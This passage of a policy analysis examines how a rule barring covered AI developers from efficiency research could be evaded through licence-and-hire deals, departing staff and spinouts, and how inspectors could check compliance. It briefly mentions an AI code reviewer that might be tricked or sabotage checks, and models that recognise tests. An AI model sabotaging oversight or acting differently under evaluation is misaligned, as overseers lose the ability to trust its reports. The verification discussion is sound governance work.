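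Nvidia's August 2026 deal with Poolside, a startup that builds AI models for programming, comes closest to the example of the optimiser. According to an investor note described in *Nvidia to pay US$6B to Inovia-backed Poolside AI to license tech* (Hemmadi, 2026), Nvidia will pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive right to use Model Factory, Poolside's platform for building models. It will also offer jobs to 109 employees and invest $1 billion. The letter to investors states that the deal is not an acquisition (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). The employees who move will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of models, while Poolside's leaders continue their projects, according to *Nvidia Gandeng Poolside dalam Kesepakatan USD 6 Miliar* (JawaPos, 2026).

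### Whether a rule on acquisitions would have caught them

In the table, the buyer is a covered developer. The table compares three possible wordings of a ban on acquiring, and also includes a deal in which the buyer wants the whole company. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models and software, for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face*.

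| Deal | Ban on buying companies | Ban on licensing private training methods | Ban on hiring a whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Missed | Probably missed, since the licence covered finished models | Caught |
| Amazon and Adept | Missed | Depends on what Amazon licensed | Caught |
| Nvidia and Groq | Missed | Missed, since the chips run finished models | Caught if the engineers' claim is right |
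| Nvidia and Poolside | Missed | Caught | Depends on Poolside's size and how many accept |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | Caught | No licence involved | No separate hiring |

Adding a control test from banking law would not help much. Nvidia invested $1 billion in Poolside at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. That bought Nvidia about 7.7% of the company, far below the banking test's 25% threshold.

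Antitrust authorities face the same problem. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, announced in January 2026 that the agency was starting to check whether these deals were attempts to avoid its merger reviews. Regulators had not undone any of them at that point, according to LexisNexis. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid review, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Nvidia says the arrangement supports innovation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*. Even if the authorities won, they would be enforcing competition law, so a deal that left plenty of competitors could pass their review and still bring a covered developer a much cheaper way to train.

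Trade secret law normally lets a company sue if a departing employee takes its private methods to a rival, but Microsoft paid Inflection not to sue over the hiring. When the buyer pays the startup as part of the deal, the startup has little reason left to protect its secrets, so a research rule can't rely on it to do so.

An outright purchase can also disrupt the maintenance of public software. Outsiders contribute improvements to Hugging Face's training libraries, and its employees review them and decide which to include. If a covered developer owned Hugging Face, those employees would work for an affiliate, and one who tested and accepted the university's optimiser might be doing restricted research, even though an outsider had made it freely available to everyone. The rule would need an exception for maintaining public software, or the library's other users would lose the improvement too.

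As a chipmaker, Nvidia might not be a covered developer. It could then buy Model Factory and build what it learned into the software that comes with its chips, which many covered developers install. Banning covered developers from buying companies or licensing private methods would not stop this, because they would receive the improvement as an ordinary software update. The freeze would apply if the improvement used a technique that was not on the list, but not if it was faster code for the same mathematics.

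A transfer clause could combine the workable parts:

> A covered developer may not train a model above 10²² operations with a technique that is not on the approved list. It may not obtain non-public restricted research by licensing it, by buying all or part of a company, or by hiring, within one year, ten or more people who together make up over a quarter of another organisation's technical staff. Reading public research is not a breach. A developer may install a security fix at once if it reports the fix within thirty days.

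The hiring limit would have covered the Adept deal and almost certainly Inflection's. Its thresholds are arbitrary, and companies would plan their hiring to stay below them. A developer could hire nine people from each of several startups, or take a fifth of a large laboratory every year. The university's two authors could also join the developer, since two people are well below the minimum, and bring everything they had learned about the optimiser since publishing it.

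## Researchers who leave and the companies they start

Limits on licensing and hiring control what a covered developer takes in, but they do not stop a researcher from quitting and immediately doing the same efficiency work at a startup.

Departures are the hardest channel to close. An inspector can find the contract and payment behind a licence-and-hire deal, but a resignation shows up only in the payroll records. The company can lock up its code, but the researcher still remembers how the training system works and which ideas failed, which is some of the most useful knowledge she has. If a developer tested 100 ideas for more efficient training in large runs and ten worked, an engineer who remembers which ten can rebuild them elsewhere with a tenth of the experiments, without copying any files. If no trigger covers her new employer, it can use everything she knows.

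The rule would also give her a reason to leave, since someone who specialises in optimisers could no longer do her job at a covered developer but could do it at a startup. Under the MIRI treaty the work would be illegal everywhere, and Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because people would fear prosecution and investors would withdraw. Under an actor-based rule, a researcher who left would not risk prosecution for continuing her work, and investors might compete to fund her.

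### Companies founded by former staff

Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, according to Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* (2026). The company raised $124 million that year but had no revenue and no large model, so it would not have met a spending, revenue or compute trigger, though any list of covered developers would include it today.

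Investors now call such companies neolabs, new laboratories that put research before products. Leonis Capital, a venture firm, counted 119 of them that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, most without revenue, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 founded over two years, with $23 billion between them. The two counts must define the category differently, but both average about $790 million per company. That average covers all the money a company has raised, not a year's spending, and a few very rich neolabs pull it up, so a typical neolab would be far below a trigger of $1 billion a year.

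Many founders held senior posts at the companies they left. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, which has raised $8 billion. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion before it had a product. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Around the start of 2026, Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to found Core Automation and David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. Smaller companies include Elorian, which former DeepMind researchers founded to work on images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026). TypeSafe AI, whose founders came from OpenAI and Meta, raised $870 million within a month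 of releasing its first model, according to Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026).

None of these companies would have met the states' revenue or compute test when it started. The table shows whether the $1 billion spending trigger could have applied, because a company that has raised less than $1 billion cannot plan to spend that much.

| Company | Founders came from | First large funding | Stated aim | Spending trigger |
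|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | $124 million, 2021 | Larger models, with an emphasis on safety | Missed |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | $1 billion, 2024 | A safe superintelligence | Missed unless it planned to spend everything in a year |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion, 2025 | AI that extends human will and judgement | Caught if it planned to spend over half in a year |
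| AMI Labs | Meta | About $1 billion, March 2026 | New designs that model the physical world | Missed unless it planned to spend everything in a year |
| Elorian | Google DeepMind | $55 million, April 2026 | AI that understands images | Missed |
| Mirendil | Anthropic | $200 million, June 2026 | AI that does AI research | Missed |
| TypeSafe AI | OpenAI and Meta | $870 million, October 2026 | Models that make decisions for other software | Missed |
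| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering | Caught if it planned to spend over five-sixths in a year |

Mirendil and Discovery Loop matter most for efficiency research because both want to automate the improvement of AI systems. Mirendil's founders left Anthropic in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. One of them, Harsh Mehta, had started and led Anthropic's effort to automate AI research, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). Large developers use systems internally to automate this work, and their terms of service bar outsiders from using their models the same way. Mirendil plans to sell similar systems to everyone else, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic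 researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026).

In November 2026 Mirendil (2026) announced another $1 billion and claimed that one researcher, directing AI agents, had trained a competitive coding model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million of computing. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $10 million buys four million hours on an H100. If the run used 40% of each chip's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the states' threshold. Eleven months after its founders left Anthropic, only a trigger based on planned spending could have covered the company.

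Discovery Loop got going even faster. Four senior researchers, including Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left Google together in August 2026. The company plans to be its own first customer, running automated experiments to improve its machine learning algorithms, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026). Dean (2026) reports in *Our Seed Round* that by December it had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. He also claims that each person is at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but does not name the metrics behind this. If the company spent its $1.2 billion evenly over two years, it would spend $600 million a year, and the rules would still not cover it.

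Google has kept some ties to Discovery Loop. Its parent, Alphabet, invested in the startup, and Google supplies it with computing, according to PYMNTS's *Google’s Longtime AI Strategist Leaving to Launch Own Company* (2026). Google's chief executive also said the two companies would collaborate on a research framework for machine learning systems. A rule on funded research could cover these ties if Google had a right to see results early or if covered developers supplied more than a quarter of the research budget. But Google could give up that right and keep its share of the budget small with little effect on the startup, because five venture firms and more than 200 individuals also invested. OpenAI also backed a former employee's startup, which coordinates groups of AI agents, in a $94 million round, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI backs a nine-month-old startup building swarms of AI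 agents*.

Some departures don't weaken the rule because the researcher moves between companies it would cover. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in 2026, and John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Some uncovered groups don't need former staff from covered developers to do efficiency research. Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion to find ways of training and running models with less data and compute, and its founders did not come from research posts at frontier developers. A rule about departures would not affect that company until it hired from a covered developer.

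### Contracts and trade secrets

An employer's most direct tool is a non-compete clause, which bars a departing worker from joining a competitor or starting a rival firm, usually for a set time and within a set area. California, where most American frontier developers have their head offices, has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872. Its code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, and in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) the state's Supreme Court declined to make an exception for narrow restraints. An owner who sells a business may still promise not to compete with the buyer, so a developer can impose a non-compete on the founders of a startup it buys, but not on its own chief scientist.

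The federal government came close to extending California's approach to the whole country. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule against almost all non-competes, but a judge in Texas halted it before it took effect (Michigan Public, *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes*, 2025). In September 2025 the commission voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected that the rule would have extinguished 30 million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states (*Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). The appeals court dismissed the main case three days after the vote, according to Gibson Dunn, the law firm whose lawyers had brought the challenge (*Trump FTC Abandons Non-Compete Clause Rule, Prioritizes Enforcement Actions*). The rule was removed from the federal code in February 2026 (PolicyRisk,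 *FTC Scraps Non-Compete Ban*, 2026). State law still governs non-competes, so a developer that moved its training team from California to Texas could use them.

British employers often use long notice periods instead. An employee on "garden leave" stays on the payroll but does no work, and still owes the employer loyalty until the notice runs out. British courts also enforce non-competes that go no further than reasonably needed to protect the employer's business. In April 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Google DeepMind was holding some staff in Britain to paid non-competes of up to a year. Pay makes the wait easier for the researcher but doesn't shorten the delay for the new employer.

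Trade secret law applies in California too, but only to particular information. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court needs evidence that someone threatens to misuse a secret before it can bar her from a job, and what she knows is not enough by itself. The best-known case concerns Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving in 2016 to found a startup, which Uber then bought. Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. That case depended on the downloaded files, and an engineer who only remembers which ten ideas worked leaves much less evidence.

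All these tools also belong to the employer, which may choose not to use them. A covered developer barred from efficiency research loses less when its optimiser team leaves, and it may hold shares in the team's new company. A regulator that wanted to prevent such departures would need its own powers.

### Public duties that follow the person

Some legal duties already continue after people leave their jobs. A former US official may never represent anyone else before the government on a specific matter she handled personally, such as a contract or a lawsuit. She may still use what she learned and can usually advise the same client in private. Intelligence staff face stricter limits. Under a 2022 statute, people who held designated posts may not work for a foreign government for 30 months after leaving. CIA employees sign a lifelong promise to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United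 States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a former officer who published a book without permission.

The closest precedent in technology restricts people by nationality and residence rather than by past job. Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and people in the United States have needed a licence to support advanced chip production at facilities in China. The rule applied even if they worked for a foreign company and had taken no secrets with them. Within days of its introduction, ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. In 2023 the government exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

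Employers could comply that fast because the rule defined the forbidden factories by measurable features, such as the size of the features on a chip. No similar measure exists for efficiency research, so a cautious startup might refuse to hire anyone from a covered developer. Jurisdiction is also weaker, because Congress can regulate American citizens abroad but has little power over a French researcher who leaves a Californian developer and goes home.

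### Evidence from changes in non-compete law

No country has barred former AI staff from a type of research, but several American states have changed their non-compete laws, which lets economists compare workers before and after. In 1985 a Michigan antitrust reform repealed the state's ban on non-competes, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) tracked job changes using patent records, which list inventors and their employers. Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change jobs, relative to inventors in states that still banned non-competes. The effect was larger for specialists in narrow technical fields, who resemble efficiency researchers more than the average inventor does.

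A later study by Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming (2015) found that the change also drove inventors out of Michigan to states where employers could not enforce the clauses. Inventors with the most influential patents were the most likely to leave. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) studied the opposite change, Hawaii's 2015 ban on non-competes for technology workers. Mobility rose by 11% and pay for new hires by 4%.

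Samila and Sorenson (2011) compared American cities from 1993 to 2002 and found that extra venture capital led to more new firms and patents in states that limited non-competes. Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara (2018) found that stricter enforcement of non-competes went with fewer spinouts in the parent company's industry, but those spinouts were larger and more likely to survive. If a research bar worked the same way, it would deter junior staff but not the strongest founders, nearly the opposite of what a regulator needs.

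Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023) examined every change in state non-compete law from 1991 to 2014. They found that an average increase in enforceability cut patenting by 16% to 19% over the next ten years, partly because knowledge spread more slowly when people stayed with their employers. This usually counts against non-competes in policy debates, but a legislature trying to slow efficiency research might see it as a benefit.

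These results may not transfer well to AI. Most inventors in the studies could not have left and raised $1 billion, and an employer can waive a contract, whereas a regulator could not waive a statute. Still, with an 8% fall, 92 of every 100 inventors who would have moved did so anyway. Contracts seem to slow departures only slightly, so a restriction would have to slow them much more to protect the rule.

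### Four ways to restrict or follow departing staff

A legislature could restrict researchers who leave or the companies they start, keep track of the researchers, or pay them to do something else. The effects differ for a junior engineer who leaves alone, a chief scientist who leaves to found a company, and a team of ten that leaves together.

A time-limited research bar would prohibit people who had worked on training at a covered developer from doing efficiency research for anyone else for a period such as a year. If methods outside keep improving threefold a year, the methods these people remember will be about a third as efficient as the best ones when a one-year bar ends. The bar would matter most when the restriction on covered developers is new, because once a developer has stopped its own efficiency research, people who leave have fewer new methods to take with them.

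The junior engineer knows only one part of the training system, so barring her protects little, and she loses a year at the start of her career. The chief scientist knows far more, but he could spend the year raising money and hiring people the rule doesn't bind. The bar would have to forbid him to supervise or advise on efficiency research as well as do it. It would work best on the ten who start a company together, because the company could not begin restricted research until the year was over, unless the foreign members went home and started without the others.

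Under a rule of inherited status, a spinout would be a covered developer from its first day. The affiliate clauses in state law don't achieve this, because a spinout may share no owners with its parent, so the statute would need its own test. A test based only on the current share of staff from covered developers could stop applying as a spinout hired more people. Discovery Loop's four founders were the whole company when they started it but only 9% of its 43 people by December. A better test might apply for three years to any company in which people who had recently left covered developers held most of the founders' shares, or made up a quarter of the technical staff at any point.

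That test would cover the chief scientist's company and the new company of ten. It would also cover the junior engineer if she founded a company alone, which seems excessive, so the statute should exempt companies that have raised very little money. The ten could avoid the test by joining a startup that already had 200 technical staff, where they would be fewer than 5% of the total. The consequences for a company that does come under the rule are severe. Mirendil, for example, exists to automate AI research, and inherited status would have made much of that work illegal from the start.

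Article IX of the MIRI draft suggests a register of key researchers. The United States and China would interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on neighbouring ones, and each person's home state could oversee the interview. The article also proposes monitoring these people's employment status and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimated 5,000 technical staff by adding up the 2,708 contributors credited on six well-known models and roughly doubling the total to allow for companies that publish no such lists. David Luan, when he ran Amazon's research on general AI, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. Attendance at the main AI conferences is about 70,000.

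A register of 5,000 people would be cheap to run. About 23 officials could do all the yearly interviews if each took one working day, including preparation and notes. But employment records are weaker evidence of a violation under an actor-based rule than under the treaty. Because the treaty's ban applies to everyone, a training specialist who takes an unexplained job at an unknown company may be breaking the law. Under a rule that applies only to covered developers, she has done nothing wrong, and the register only records where she went.

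That record could still help, although the junior engineer would probably not be on it and newspapers would report the chief scientist's move anyway. If ten people left one developer for one new company in the same month, the regulator would know to check whether the developer was still directing their work. Like a cap on staff, the register will lose value as AI systems do more of the research, because, as Scher points out, AI systems are harder to find than people. A company like Mirendil may need only one researcher to train a model.

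Scher and colleagues also cite a precedent for paying people. The International Science and Technology Center grew out of American efforts to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in 1992, and it opened in Moscow in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, the member governments chose which to fund, and the centre paid the scientists. This gave the scientists a reason not to sell their knowledge abroad, and the sponsors learned who the scientists were and what they were doing.

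Some evidence suggests that such grants worked. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, but scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. The survey measured stated intentions, and the scientists who won grants may already have differed from the others.

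It was hard to direct the money to weapons scientists. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office examined a similar programme run by the Department of Energy and found that more than half of the scientists on the projects it reviewed had never claimed any weapons experience. Some institutes said the money helped them recruit young scientists. A programme for AI researchers could also end up training new ones. The Moscow centre also depended on its host country, and its headquarters moved to Kazakhstan after Russia withdrew in 2015.

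The two labour markets differ even more. Soviet weapons scientists' salaries had collapsed, so a modest grant made a large difference. Paying 500 AI researchers $2 million each would cost $1 billion a year. A government could afford that, but one neolab can raise as much in a single round. The junior engineer might well accept the offer, but the chief scientist probably would not, because his company might be worth billions. Mirendil's valuation went from $1 billion in June 2026 to a reported $5 billion in November. The offer might still split the team of ten, since some would prefer a secure job. A government could make the work more attractive by offering large amounts of computing for safety research, which money alone doesn't always buy.

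| Design | Junior engineer | Chief scientist | Team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year research bar | Costs her a lot and protects little | Delays his research but not his fundraising | Delays their research, unless some go abroad |
| Inherited status | Applies only if she founds a well-funded company | Applies to his company | Applies to a new company but not to a large existing one |
| Register | Probably not listed | Adds little to the news reports | Shows ten moves to one employer |
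| Paid alternative work | Likely to accept | Unlikely to accept | May split the team |

Inherited status fits an actor-based rule best because it regulates companies and leaves individuals free to work at any university or established startup. A small register would help enforce it, and covered developers could supply most of the entries by reporting departures. A research bar might be worth adding for a few dozen senior people during the first year or two.

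### Freedom of occupation

The main objection to a research bar is that it punishes people for where they used to work. If two researchers at the same startup ran the same experiment, only the one who had come from a covered developer would break the law. Germany's constitution and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights both protect the freedom to choose an occupation. American courts have deferred to legislatures on most economic regulation since the 1930s, so the objection there would be more political than constitutional, although a limit on research could also raise free speech claims. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it adopted its noncompete rule, argued that taking away economic liberty also chills speech, religious practice and the right to organise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Moves to Stop Defending Worker Noncompete Rule*.

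One reply is that the bar would leave most of the occupation open, since the engineer could still build products, test models for safety or do machine learning in a hospital. But someone who has spent ten years on optimisers would lose her specialty, as a surgeon would if she could practise only general medicine.

Paying the barred researchers would address more of the objection. German law allows a non-compete for at most two years after the job ends, and only if the employer pays at least half of the worker's last earnings. A research bar could work the same way, with the covered developer paying. Barring more people would then cost the developer more, which would discourage the legislature from including junior staff.

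Supporters could also argue that people accept the bar when they take a job at a covered developer, just as intelligence officers agree to have their books reviewed. That argument is fair for people hired after the law passes, but existing staff never agreed to the bar, and they have the most valuable knowledge.

A bar would also give employers more power over their staff. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of misusing confidential information. They denied it in an open letter and warned that the dismissals could make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. If dismissal also shut researchers out of their field for a year, they would have more reason to keep quiet, including about breaches of the research rule. The legislature could exempt dismissed researchers, but a developer could then free a whole team from the bar by firing it.

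## What inspectors can check at a small number of developers

Supporters of an actor-based rule can concede that some researchers will leave and still argue that a regulator can check the companies they leave. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Covered developers are few, and the regulator knows who they are.
2. They have records, computers and staff that inspectors can examine.
3. They already let outside auditors in.
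4. A regulator can therefore check their compliance at a tolerable cost.

### How many organisations and people to watch

A high trigger would limit the rule to the five to ten American firms that build frontier systems. They would have to apply for licences, so the regulator would not need to search for them. If the legislature also covered spinouts through an inherited-status test, the regulator might have to inspect dozens of companies, some with only a few employees.

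Scher describes three kinds of violator that a treaty on AI research would have to deal with:

- A state may run a covert project with good security and secret data centres, and inspectors may not know that it exists.
- An established organisation, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, is very good at developing AI, generally obeys the law and is already familiar to inspectors.
- Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources may carry on for ideological reasons. They would probably make progress slowly unless they found a completely new approach.

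A domestic actor-based rule applies only to established organisations, since academics may lawfully do the research and foreign states don't hold licences. The regulator therefore avoids what Scher regards as the hardest problem for a treaty, finding secret data centres worldwide. A covered developer could still set up a secret data centre, but it would have to pay for the chips and electricity, and the regulator could examine its accounts.

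The number of people to watch depends heavily on who the rule covers. The table combines estimates from Scher and colleagues with the assumption, also used for the register of key researchers, that an official spends one working day a year on each person.

| Group | Estimated size | Officials needed for yearly interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 23 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | About 320 |
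| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | About 4,500 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | About 45,000 for every 10 million people |

An actor-based rule would need to cover only the group in the top row. A content-based rule that included universities would need to cover roughly the second group, and the MIRI treaty, which also restricts chip research, would need to cover part of the third. The hardware figure counts everyone at companies such as TSMC and Samsung, but Scher and colleagues think only a few thousand of them may be crucial researchers.

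These counts are rough. Conference attendance counts people who go to several conferences more than once and leaves out researchers who go to none. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025), an August 2025 talk, puts the technical staff of top AI companies at only 1,000 to 2,000. The estimate of 5,000 is based on 2,708 credited contributors, 544 of them from Chinese companies, so an American law would bind fewer people. Even if the true number were 10,000, the regulator would need only about 45 interviewers.

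Monitoring only a small number of developers also limits the harm that monitoring can do. Scher warns that governments could misuse his mechanisms for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. An actor-based rule would confine that risk to the staff of a few licensed companies, whereas a topic-based rule would extend it to every university with a computer science department.

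### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher's catalogue groups possible checks by target.

| Target | Number | Examples | Use at a covered developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations | Mainly whistleblowers, interviews and warrants |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, research plans, attestations, records | Most of them |
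| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what AI models are asked to do | All, if the regulator can monitor the chips |
| The spread of knowledge and AI models | 3 | Keeping algorithms and data secret, securing models that can do AI research | Little, since outsiders may do the research |

Five of the 28 mechanisms are not verification in the usual sense. Educating researchers about the rules, for example, makes a breach less likely but does not show whether one has happened. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Some mechanisms could start at once, while others, especially chip monitoring, still need a lot of technical work.

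A hypothetical case shows what the checks on declared organisations could find. A covered developer has a permitted project to stop its training runs from crashing. Four engineers on the project also look for an optimiser that needs fewer operations, which is research the rule forbids. They run a hundred small experiments, then test the most promising optimiser in one large run.

**Resident auditors** would work full time inside the developer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and now has two at each. Meat companies may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. At the developer, auditors could attend planning meetings, read experiment logs and question the four engineers. They would easily learn that the crash project existed and who worked on it. They might still miss the optimiser, because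 the change can be a few lines of code among many thousands, and only someone who knew the field well would see what it was for. Scher notes that few people have the skills to advance the frontier, so the regulator would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

**AI-assisted code review** would screen all the developer's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. The AI reviewer would report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would see few trade secrets. Unlike human auditors, it could read every line that the four engineers submitted, and it would have a good chance of noticing a new optimiser. But it could not read code that the engineers kept on a private machine. Scher adds that inspectors must be sure that the review happens every time, and that the reviewing model is competent, resists attempts to trick it and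 does not sabotage the checks. A regulator could test the reviewer by planting violations in the code and counting how many it found.

**Pre-registration** would require the developer to submit its research plans before starting work. Medical researchers already do something similar for clinical trials, though Scher thinks automated screening could be much faster. It would mainly catch honest mistakes, such as a team not realising its project was restricted. The four engineers would register the crash project and leave out the optimiser. If an auditor later found the optimiser, the engineers could not claim to have misunderstood the rule, because they had hidden the work from the register.

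**Signed attestations** would require five or more employees from different divisions to state regularly that the company was not doing or planning restricted research. Scher models this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes American chief executives certify their companies' financial reports each quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. Attestations would cost very little, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent violator. In the invented case, all the signatories might be honest and not know about the four engineers. Attestations would work better against a project that management had ordered, since someone would have to lie or refuse to sign.

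Scher's list of ways to detect covert projects includes whistleblowers, but they would also help inspectors at licensed developers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Larger projects are more likely to be reported. If each participant had a 2% chance of reporting a project in a year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87% for a project with 100 people and 8% for one with four.

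**Record-keeping** would require the developer to preserve meeting notes, code changes and logs of chip activity, and to hand over whatever inspectors asked for. A cryptographic signature on each entry would reveal any later alteration. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results because the work is hard to do otherwise, so even a secret project tends to produce records. Inspectors could also compare the records with the company's products. If the logs showed no training run large enough to produce a released model, they would be incomplete. Scher considers records easier to introduce than resident auditors, and probably more acceptable to companies, but weaker as evidence. In the invented case, the logs would list the hundred experiments, but an inspector would need a reason to look at them.

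**Tests for unexplained capability gains** would have outsiders measure the developer's models over time. The MIRI treaty limits compute and research, so a clear improvement would suggest that somebody had broken one of the limits. Under an actor-based rule without a method freeze, the improvement might come from public research, so it would not prove a violation by itself. The regulator could compare the developer with uncovered groups and ask questions if the developer's models improved faster. But published estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from 3-fold to 60-fold, so the saving from the four engineers' optimiser, perhaps a third of the compute, would be too small to notice. Scher adds that researchers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities from the resources that went into it, and that models are getting better at recognising tests. He would use a surprising score only as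 a reason to investigate.

The regulator could also monitor the engineers' work devices, or make them work in secure rooms without personal phones, as people who handle classified documents do. Cloud companies already monitor their chips for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, and similar software might help the regulator recognise forbidden experiments from power and memory use. This would be difficult at a developer that is still allowed to train models below the ceiling, because a test of a new optimiser looks like any other training in that data.

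Scher expects the best methods for declared organisations to be automated code review and monitoring of what AI models are asked to do, with human review only when something looks wrong. He remains uncertain how easy research restrictions would be to verify. In his 2025 talk, he called verifying a research ban one of the weak points of the MIRI plan.

### What outsiders could see by December 2026

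Frontier developers let outside evaluators test their models, but the evaluators look for dangerous behaviour, not for forbidden research. Until recently, most had a short time with a nearly finished model before its release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates from developers' and evaluators' reports. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

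Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before release and much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures. Apollo is an evaluation group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. The objection is stronger for a rule on research, because inspectors can learn almost nothing from a finished model about which experiments led to it.

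Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR had more direct access to confidential information, and more control over what it published, than in its earlier work with developers.

The closest existing work to checking a research restriction is METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its evidence included five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such evidence is enough to test whether a company's account is consistent, but METR still relied largely on what Anthropic chose to tell it.

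In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Its six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR may publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

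Anthropic gives most other evaluators less access than it gives METR. Reuters describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Those in the lowest tier investigate one narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report.

OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may receive partly trained models, source code, training data and technical documents, and talk to the engineers responsible, according to a company statement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring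 in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms are narrower than that list suggests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information to protect its intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

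| Evaluator and developer | Team or period | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced October | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessors have | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
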